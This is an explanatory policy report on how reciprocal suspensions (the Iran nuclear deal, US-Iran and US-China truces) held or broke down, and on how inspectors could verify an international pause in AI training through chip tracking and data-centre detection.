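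Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement and wanted Iran to stay. They had lifted their own sanctions as promised, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because the United States threatened to bar foreign firms that traded with Iran from the American market and banking system. The three governments set up a payments company, INSTEX, in January 2019 to get around this threat, but it did not complete its first transaction, for medical goods, until March 2020.

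Iran argued that it had accepted the limits in exchange for trade, and that removing laws that no longer made any difference was not a real step in return. The Europeans answered that they couldn't order a private bank to lend. Both descriptions were accurate. The Europeans could control their own sanctions but not the commercial effect of lifting them, and the deal did not specify how much oil Iran should be able to sell or who would make up a shortfall.

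In May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, Iran began dropping its commitments in stages. It gave the remaining parties 60 days at a time to restore its oil sales and banking links, and said it would reverse its steps if they did.

| Date | Limit that Iran stopped observing |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Size of its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| July 2019 | Enrichment above 3.67% |
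| September 2019 | Research on advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges, the last limit on its enrichment |

Paragraph 26 gives Iran a strong case against the United States. Its case against the Europeans is weaker, since they had not re-imposed sanctions, but Iran could not raise enrichment from 3.67% to 4.5% in response to the United States and still keep to the lower level for the Europeans. When several parties each provide a benefit in return for one indivisible suspension and one defaults, the others must either make up the lost benefit or lose the suspension.

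### Hostile acts outside the text

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal covered nuclear work and sanctions. It did not address assassination, and it mentioned sabotage only in a promise to help Iran with nuclear security. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, and two days later Iran dropped its last limit on enrichment. Iran had already planned to reduce its compliance further at about that time, so the killing probably didn't determine the date.

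Later attacks were more clearly connected to Iran's increases in uranium enrichment. In November 2020 assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remote-controlled machine gun, and within days the Iranian parliament voted to require enrichment to 20% and restrict inspections. In April 2021 saboteurs cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges, and Iran began enriching to 60%, most of the way to the 90% used in weapons. Iran blamed both attacks on Israel, which was not a party to the 2015 nuclear deal.

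Iran presented these steps as answers to aggression. Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran had no credible civilian use for such material. The agreement supports the European position to the extent that no paragraph made the nuclear limits conditional on Iran's safety from attack. But a government whose scientists are being killed will come under pressure at home to retaliate, and exceeding the limits was an obvious way for Iran to do so.

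Attacks can also end monitoring. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes how Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and blocked access to its bombed nuclear sites after the Israeli and U.S. attacks of June 2025. Iran's safeguards agreement still legally required it to admit inspectors, but from then on nobody outside Iran could check how much enriched uranium it had left or where that uranium was.

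In an AI pause, the most likely hostile act is theft. If hackers working for Birch stole the weights of Alder's best model during the pause, Birch could say that it had kept its promise because it had not trained anything, but Alder would almost certainly restart training.

### The interest in alleging a breach: the snapback of 2025

The 2015 deal had a procedure for complaints, in paragraph 36, with a time limit for each stage:

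1. A Joint Commission of the parties has 15 days to resolve the complaint.
2. A party that is still dissatisfied can take it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside or instead of this, either side of the dispute can ask a three-member advisory board for an opinion within 15 days, which binds nobody.
3. The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied and regards the matter as "significant non-performance", it may stop performing, notify the Security Council, or do both.

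Under paragraph 37, the old UN sanctions then return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wants them back can veto that decision. The process takes about 65 days if nobody extends a deadline. No neutral body decides whether there was a breach, so the accuser judges its own complaint. The negotiators chose this design to stop Russia or China from shielding Iran with a veto.

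The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, in August 2020, more than two years after it had left the deal. It argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint under paragraph 36 in January 2020 but did not press it while diplomacy continued. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council of significant non-performance. They said they had kept their commitments and that Iran had deliberately abandoned its commitments since 2019. By August 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the permitted size, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%.

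Iran, backed by Russia and China, called the notification void. It argued that the United States had broken the deal first, and that the Europeans had failed to deliver trade, had then kept some sanctions due to end in October 2023, and had never completed the steps in paragraph 36. The Europeans answered that they had spent years trying to resolve the complaint and had exhausted the procedure.

The Europeans had a strong interest in alleging a breach that summer, because their power to restore the sanctions would expire on 18 October. The deadline explains the timing, but it does not affect whether Iran had exceeded the limits. IAEA inspectors had measured Iran's uranium stock before the war, and Iran did not deny exceeding the limits. The Europeans also offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its 60% uranium and resumed talks with the United States. A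 government that only wanted a pretext would have been less likely to offer an extension, though its conditions were hard for a country that had just been bombed to accept.

On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but the Europeans thought the agreement inadequate. Ten days later only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

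The snapback worked as intended, but it did not settle the dispute. Iran had clearly exceeded the limits, but it could plausibly claim that paragraph 26 allowed it to. The text is unclear on whether governments that had withheld some of their own performance could still use the procedure. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which mattered a good deal because China was the main buyer of Iranian oil.

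### The Islamabad memorandum of 2026

After two wars, talks between Iran and the United States produced a new reciprocal suspension. Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed it on 17 June 2026, with Pakistan as mediator. Under paragraph 9 of the copy published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), Iran would maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program", and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. These terms apply while the two governments negotiate a final deal, for which they allowed 60 days.

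In the memorandum, both governments also declared an end to military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon. The United States would immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil and lift its naval blockade within 30 days, in proportion to the shipping Iran allowed to resume. Iran would use its "best efforts" to arrange safe passage for commercial ships from the Persian Gulf.

The negotiators did not define the nuclear status quo. Fortune quotes an explanation that they meant Iran would make no further advances. *Ceasefire Without End* (Stuster, 2026) calls this an easy promise, because much of Iran's nuclear material lay under rubble. The promise was also nearly impossible to check without inspectors at the bombed sites to record the status quo. Davenport reports that the IAEA's head said in June that inspections would take place, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there was no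 plan to give access to the attacked facilities.

Several American promises depended on others. The declaration that ended the war covered each side's "allies", but Israel had not signed it, and Prime Minister Netanyahu said it did not bind his country. Stuster adds that the Gulf states were unlikely to pay for the $300 billion reconstruction plan, and that a 2015 law required Congress to review any nuclear agreement with Iran before the president could lift sanctions.

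Fighting resumed within about two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. According to Burkov, the two sides agreed at talks in Qatar on 1 July to set up a channel for discussing ceasefire violations. On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers in the strait. Raufoglu reported in *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles* that within hours the United States revoked the licence for Iranian oil sales and began a new round of strikes.

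The American military command called the tanker attacks "a clear violation of the ceasefire", and an official said they had to have consequences. According to Business Standard's *Clear violation of MoU*, Iran's foreign ministry said Iran had tried in good faith to meet its obligations. In NDTV Profit's *'Breach Of Commitment, MoU Violation'* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister said the United States had violated Article 10 by revoking the licence and Articles 1 and 2 by attacking. He also counted Israel's actions in Lebanon and American threats as earlier breaches by Washington.

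Part of the dispute was about who controlled the strait. Iran wanted ships to follow a route it chose and coordinate with its armed forces. Its foreign ministry listed violations of its rules for the strait among the reasons the memorandum no longer worked. The memorandum does not mention a compulsory route. Iran could argue that its duty to "make arrangements" for safe passage let it choose one, but the Americans had expected open passage.

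If Iran attacked the tankers, it broke its promise on safe passage, whatever route they were taking. The American response also went beyond the text. The United States had agreed to lift the blockade in proportion to the return of shipping, so it could have slowed or stopped lifting it when ships came under attack. But it had attached no such condition to the oil waivers, which were to last until it ended the sanctions. The memorandum had no rule on how either side could respond to a breach, and the new channel was less than a week old.

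Both governments also had reasons to find fault with each other. Iran hoped to make money from the strait, and by late August Trump preferred economic pressure to reviving the original terms, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The accusations became very broad. On 16 July, *Third betrayal of diplomacy* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, carried the foreign ministry's claim that American attacks had violated every element of the memorandum. That cannot be literally true, because several of the memorandum's fourteen paragraphs concerned a final deal that did not yet exist.

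On 1 December the United States and Iran still had no new agreement, and the United States was again blockading Iranian ports. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later.

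### When the law lets a party stop performing

The rule lawyers call *exceptio non adimpleti contractus* lets a party withhold its own performance while the other side fails to perform. Contract law in many countries accepts some version of this rule, and Alder and Birch could rely on it if they signed a contract. Its place in international law is less certain.

Many reciprocal suspensions are not treaties. The Paris text was explicit about this, the Leap Day deal consisted of press statements, and the US government described the 2015 deal as political commitments. Stuster notes that memoranda of understanding like the Islamabad one are generally not binding either. A government doesn't break the law merely by ceasing to perform such a deal, but it may still break other obligations, such as a safeguards agreement, a Security Council resolution or the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

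Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to a material breach, meaning repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A late report would not normally qualify. If a treaty has many parties, the others can suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Its drafters had disarmament treaties in mind for this last rule, which would also suit a multilateral AI pause because one country's secret training could endanger all the others.

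A state can also respond to a smaller breach with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the offender comply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The state may not use force, and it must end the countermeasure once the other side complies.

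The International Court of Justice considered all three arguments in 2011, in a case between Greece and the country now called North Macedonia. Greece objected to its neighbour's use of the name "Macedonia", but in an Interim Accord of 1995 it promised not to object to its neighbour's membership of international organisations as long as it joined under a provisional name. The court found that Greece had objected to North Macedonia's admission to NATO in 2008. Greece denied breaking the accord, and argued that any failure to perform was justified by its neighbour's own breaches.

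The court ruled against Greece by fifteen votes to one. It found only one breach by North Macedonia, whose army had used a symbol banned by the accord but stopped doing so in 2004. The court held that this breach was not material and that Greece had not shown it was the reason for its objection in 2008. The objection also could not be a countermeasure, because the breach had ended four years earlier. The court therefore saw no need to decide whether the *exceptio* exists in international law. Judge Bruno Simma wrote separately that Article 60 leaves no room for it.

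Iran's first reductions in its nuclear commitments in 2019 would have come close to meeting the conditions for a countermeasure. Iran stated its complaint, gave 60 days' notice of further steps, started with steps it could reverse and offered to return to the limits. Its 60% enrichment in 2021 is much harder to defend as proportionate, and the knowledge its engineers gained is permanent. In July 2026 the United States could easily show that it was responding to the tanker attacks, since it acted within hours. But countermeasures cannot include air strikes, so it would have had to justify those as self-defence, even though the tankers, according to Burkov, belonged to Qatar and Saudi Arabia, not the United States.

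## The American-Chinese suspension of export controls

The United States and China have kept a reciprocal suspension going for more than a year without inspectors or an arbitrator. It suspends controls on minerals that chipmakers need and on sales to Chinese technology companies. It is a trade deal, and neither side promised to train fewer AI models, but any international pause in AI would need the agreement of the same two governments.

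### The Geneva truce of May 2025

In April 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles.

The United States and China announced a truce in Geneva on 12 May 2025. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side would act by 14 May to suspend 24 percentage points of its tariff for 90 days, while keeping 10 points, and to cancel its later increases. According to the text in Geopolitechs' *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva*, China also promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

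Within three weeks, each side accused the other of breaking the truce. China was slow to issue rare earth licences, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. On 30 May President Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States had undermined it. Since the truce began, Washington had warned companies against using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, stopped sales of chip-design software to China, and said it would revoke Chinese students' visas.

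The Geneva text did not clearly support either complaint. The United States had promised only to change its tariffs, so its new restrictions on chips did not break the agreement. China had promised to lift countermeasures "against the United States", and it required licences for rare earth exports to every country. But China had announced that requirement on the same day as its retaliatory tariffs, so American negotiators could reasonably have thought the agreement covered it. China suspended its sanctions on named American companies but kept the licence requirement.

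Talks in London in June eased the dispute. China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States withdrew several of its restrictions, including the one on design software. In August the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the tariff truce to 10 November.

### The Affiliates Rule and China's response

The truce nearly collapsed again that autumn. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, are both on it. Until September 2025 this licence requirement did not automatically apply to a listed company's subsidiaries, so the company could try to buy through them.

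BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on 29 September to close this gap. Under the rule, a foreign company had to meet its listed owners' licence requirements if they held 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly (Mondaq, 2026). Listed owners' shares were added together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The firm had to meet the stricter of its owners' requirements, even if these came from the owner with the smaller share.

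The rule also extends the foreign direct product rules to such affiliates. These require an American licence for some goods made outside the United States with American technology. Makers of advanced chips nearly always use it, so a Chinese company's subsidiary could lose suppliers in Taiwan or the Netherlands as well as in the United States.

The Affiliates Rule adds little for the most powerful AI chips, because any company headquartered in China already needed a licence for those. It matters more for less advanced chips and for the machines, parts and software that Chinese companies need to make their own chips. Suspending the rule therefore made it easier for Chinese companies to build a chip industry, but it didn't give China free access to the best AI chips.

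On 9 October China announced much wider controls of its own, covering five more rare earths, lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The ministry would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. This was a serious threat because, according to figures in The National, China refines 91% of the world's magnet rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, and on 14 October both countries began charging fees on each other's ships.

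### What they exchanged at Busan

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend most of these measures for a year. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (2025) noted that the White House had released only a fact sheet, although a formal agreement was supposed to follow. China's commerce ministry published a shorter account. The table shows the main terms and their later extensions.

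| Side | Suspension or return step | Legal instrument | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Affiliates Rule | BIS final rules, November 2025 and November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| US | 24 points of tariff on Chinese goods | Executive order | Due to end on 10 November 2026, but the Supreme Court struck down the tariff itself in February |
| US | Port fees on Chinese ships | Trade Representative's notices under Section 301 | 10 November 2026, then extended with the truce |
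| China | Controls of 9 October 2025 on rare earths, batteries and other goods | Commerce ministry announcements, November 2025 and November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Commerce ministry announcements, November 2025 and November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| China | 24 points of tariff on American goods | Finance ministry announcements | 10 January 2027 |
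| China | Port fees on American ships | Transport ministry announcement | 10 November 2026 at first |
| China | Purchase of 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year | None; the White House listed it in its fact sheet | End of 2028 |

The United States also halved its fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods to 10% by executive order, as *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025) reports.

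The two accounts differed most on minerals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) stated that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. China's ministry said only that it would suspend the measures of 9 October, and its licensing requirements from April stayed in force. The fact sheet's provision for general licences, which China would issue for the benefit of American users and their suppliers, partly reconciled the two accounts. Still, an official who expected the controls to disappear would see every delayed licence as a breach, even if the officials who had suspended only the October measures considered the delay routine.

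After the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026, the United States could no longer bring back the 24 percentage points of tariffs it had suspended, while China could still restore its own. Washington began replacing the lost tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against unfair foreign practices. The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) describes the Busan deal as capping the tariffs of Trump's second term at about 20%. The American promise on tariffs therefore became a promise to stay under that cap.

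### The extensions to January 2027

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 24 September 2026 that the truce would continue for two more months. The announcement did not by itself change any regulation, and for the next six weeks the Affiliates Rule was still due to return on 10 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on the afternoon of 5 November and published it on 9 November, the last day of the old suspension. The new end date is 10 January 2027, but the document uses both "through" and "until", so it is unclear whether the suspension covers that day. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the Affiliates Rule has not changed and will take effect again unless BIS takes further action.

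BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not mention China or Busan. The suspension therefore doesn't legally depend on anything China does, and Washington could let it lapse without accusing China of a breach. The controls would then return, as in a snapback, but nobody would have to file a complaint first.

On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October controls, also to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The newspaper describes this as part of a broader suspension of countermeasures, which presumably includes the port fees. The National reports that China's finance ministry suspended 24 points of the tariff for another two months and kept the remaining 10. USTR extended both its suspension of the port fees and 178 exemptions from older tariffs.

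China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium and the other minerals to the United States had its own end date, originally 27 November 2026. On 24 November China extended it to 27 January 2027, according to VOA (2026). China also kept its stricter checks on graphite exports suspended. A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force, as did the ordinary licensing rules. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the extension was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

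If the rest of the truce lapses on 10 January, the ban will stay suspended for another 17 days unless China decides otherwise. The extra days probably result from adding two months to a later expiry date rather than from a deliberate concession.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 6 November, the day after BIS filed its extension, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, held a call with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said China must honour its commitments "fully and immediately", and Greer named farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. Newsroom America's *Bessent Presses China's He Lifeng on Full, Immediate Implementation of Busan Arrangement* (2026) notes that the Treasury also raised recent Chinese actions but did not specify them.

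China expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. The National links the complaint to new sanctions on two Chinese companies over their alleged ties to a network shipping oil for Cuba. The White House fact sheet contains no promise to refrain from new sanctions, so the complaint concerned conduct outside the Busan terms. China could still reasonably question the value of a truce if Washington kept sanctioning Chinese companies on other grounds.

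The American complaint about minerals can't be checked against the fact sheet. Greer had said in October that rare earths were arriving, but not at the agreed volume or pace, according to Mint's *'Fully and immediately'*. The fact sheet gives neither a volume nor a pace for rare earths. The negotiators may have agreed on figures in private, but nobody outside the two governments could check the complaint against those.

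The American case was stronger on farm goods. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. China had agreed in May to buy $17 billion of these other goods a year. The day before the call, China's commerce ministry said it was open to buying more American farm goods if both sides carried out the tariff cuts they had proposed in September, which would cover about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

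This was an ordinary offer if the ministry meant purchases beyond the May pledge. If it meant the pledge itself, China was adding a condition to a promise it had made nearly six months earlier, much as the United States did with North Korea in 2008.

### New chip controls and a tariff threat

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American AI chips can rent them in foreign data centres. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent's Treasury was thus tightening chip controls while he pressed China to keep the trade truce.

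Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen.

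This did not break the promise to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which is a separate regulation. But both rules restrict what Chinese companies can do through businesses abroad, so Washington took back some of the suspension's practical benefit while fully complying with its terms. China did not mention chip controls in its public account of the Shenzhen meeting, and the truce continued.

The tariff plan followed on 25 November. USTR (2026) found that manufacturing practices in 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. For China it proposed a general rate of 20%, which would include the 12.5% tariff it had announced in July over forced labour. Some products would face a 10% rate, and others would be exempt in line with American commitments to China, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026).

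Greer told CNBC that China understood there would be some level of tariffs and that this "falls within that understanding" (The New Indian Express, *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*, 2026). The 20% rate fits under the Busan ceiling as The Business Times describes it. But the new tariffs would come on top of those from Trump's first term, and Bloomberg Economics estimates that China would face an average rate of about 31%.

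The plan also includes a threat to raise the rate to 40%, but the trigger is unclear. Kelley Drye describes the condition as China's failure to adequately address the issues in the overcapacity investigation. An unnamed American official quoted in Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* linked it to non-compliance with the trade deal. China could keep every promise it made at Busan and still have excess factories, in which case the rate could rise under the first condition but not the second. The threat would deter a breach better if China knew exactly what would trigger the increase.

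China said it firmly opposed the plan and reserved the right to respond. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) also quotes a commerce ministry spokesman as saying that the United States had exempted the products in the $30 billion arrangement. He hoped Washington would speed up its internal procedures and put the tariff cuts into effect. Public comments on the American plan are due by 5 January and hearings begin on 25 January, so USTR will not finish the process before the truce is due to expire.

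### Counting instead of inspecting

The two governments have no agreed way to verify each other's performance, and each keeps its own tally. A former senior American official told The National that the Treasury and the White House were tracking Chinese purchases of farm goods, GE engines and Boeing aircraft as well as minerals, and that some officials thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered". The two countries now have a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They can raise disputes there, but no neutral party rules on them.

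Promises to suspend tariffs and regulations are easy to check, because anyone can read the BIS rule and an importer will soon notice if customs officers charge the wrong rate. This helps explain how the truce has lasted without inspectors. A government that secretly restored a tariff would collect hardly any money from it, whereas an AI developer could gain a great deal from a secret training run. A pause on AI would therefore need checks on chips in data centres.

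Soybean purchases can also be counted, but the result depends on the measure. The US Department of Agriculture publishes sales every week, and Chinese customs officials publish arrivals every month. A cargo sold in December may arrive in February, so the two sets of figures can lead to different conclusions about the same year. Under the fact sheet, China had until the end of 2025 to buy a first 12 million tonnes. Bessent later put the deadline at the end of February 2026. China reached the total in January, after the first deadline but before the second, and neither government contested the timing.

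The soybean pledge was also fairly easy for China to keep. Before the trade war worsened, China often bought about 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, and its large state-owned companies can buy when the government tells them to. European governments had no such control over the banks and oil companies that Iran wanted back after 2018.

The $17 billion pledge for other farm goods is harder to measure. Its value depends on prices as well as quantities, and China owes only a prorated share for 2026. That share is about $10.7 billion if counted from mid-May, or $8.5 billion if counted from 1 July.

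China promised to issue licences for rare earth exports, but the available customs data measure the tonnes that left the country. Those exports remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. This could be because officials are refusing applications or processing them slowly, or because foreign buyers have stocked up or found other suppliers.

Licence counts would be better evidence, but China publishes no regular figures on applications and refusals, so American officials depend heavily on what companies tell them. Even a full count could mislead, because one general licence may cover shipments that would otherwise have needed dozens of separate licences. To judge whether the promise was kept, the governments would need the number of applications, the waiting times and the reasons for refusal.

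Compliance with some promises cannot be measured. China agreed to stop chemicals used to make fentanyl from reaching the United States, but nobody knows how much smugglers send. An increase in seizures could mean more smuggling or better policing. China also promised to end retaliation against American chip companies. Outsiders can see whether it has closed an investigation, but they cannot tell whether a later one is retaliation or ordinary law enforcement.

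Short renewals make up for some of these gaps. The truce ran for 90 days from May 2025, then another 90, then a year, and now two months. At each expiry, each government decides whether the other has done enough to justify continuing, without having to prove a breach. If one side cheats, the other also loses only a few months of the cheating side's performance, provided the measures it suspended still work when it restores them.

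Renewals have drawbacks as well. Companies cannot plan around a rule that may return in eight weeks, and every deadline is a chance to make new demands. Renewals also suit a party that gains from delay. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by Head Topics, thinks China's goal is to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The United States could also be using the time to find minerals elsewhere. At the start of December, the two governments were still negotiating an extension beyond January, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami mid-month.

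### The AI dialogue and incident channel

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed at the September summit in Washington to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next meeting was to be held by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

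Neither measure limits AI development. Both countries can train models of any size and release what they like, and neither has suspended anything in return for the dialogue. A channel could still help prevent a crisis. If an AI system attacked a Chinese bank from servers in the United States, American officials could quickly explain that their government had not ordered it. But they have not publicly promised to do so, and China would have to decide whether to believe them.

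Trump and Xi apparently went a little further in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. In November 2024, the two governments did put in writing a narrower understanding that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

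Without a text, it isn't clear whether Bessent's account covers every choice of target or only the decision to start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the idea but that commanders could come to rely on machines under wartime pressure unless someone defined which decisions must stay with people. Even a written rule would be very hard to check from outside, because an officer who approves a machine's target list is "involved" in the decision whether the review took ten seconds or an hour.

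## What inspectors could see during an AI pause

A pause in AI training would be easier to check than a promise about military decisions, because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Whether inspectors could see enough depends on how small a run the agreement forbids and how much each government lets the other see inside its data centres.

### What leaves a trace

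Researchers usually count AI chips in equivalents of the H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A training run on 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as much as roughly 9,000 American homes, and needs large cooling equipment. Each chip processes its share of the data, then the chips exchange corrections to the model before starting the next step. This makes the site's power use rise and fall with each step and sends heavy traffic between the chips. None of this shows what the model is learning or how capable it has become.

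Inspectors can easily watch a known data centre from outside, but they can't easily see what work it is doing. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers (inference). Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that both consist of basic arithmetic. To tell training from inference, inspectors need instruments or people inside the building.

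Undeclared chips are hard to find because they look like other computer equipment from a distance. The factories are much easier to watch. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Sales records also help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers use.) Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

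Research that lowers the compute needed for a given model can undo a limit on training, and it leaves the fewest traces because much of it consists of thinking and small experiments. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The best evidence of such research comes from people, since only hundreds or thousands of experts can contribute to the most advanced work. But a well-known researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project or taken a job in another field.

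### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under supervision. Inspectors must therefore keep supervised chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to supervised sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort goes into supervising known chips. They consider this manageable because inspectors can, as a last resort, cut the power to a site. Tracking new chips also looks manageable while few factories can make them, since governments could halt production if other measures failed. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They call the size at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking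 point".

For satellites, they put this at about 10,000 H100s. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres. It detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. The table combines their descriptions with a rough calculation of how long each site would take to complete a training run, assuming that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity.

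| Size of site | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months | 79 years |

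The limit in an agreement therefore strongly affects whether inspectors could detect a violation. Alder and Birch agreed to stop runs above 10^26 operations for six months. To exceed that limit within the six months, Birch would need about 16,000 H100s, which would probably be visible in satellite images if they were all in one place. If the limit were 10^24, a container of chips could exceed it in less than a year. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set an outright ban, at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

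Inspectors could use electricity records to list sites to visit, but not to show that any of them was training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and most of them do work other than training models. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use far more than that, and smelters and paper mills draw steady power too.

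All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Scher and Thiergart trust satellites even less. They expect that a government could spread one training run over several smaller sites and accept the extra cost, so they would track chips from the factory onwards and use the search for secret buildings as a supplement. If tracking works, the search for hidden chips matters mostly at the start of an agreement, because no new chips can be hidden later. But the inspectors' task would still get harder as research reduced the compute needed to train a given model.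 If that compute keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 10,000 in two years.

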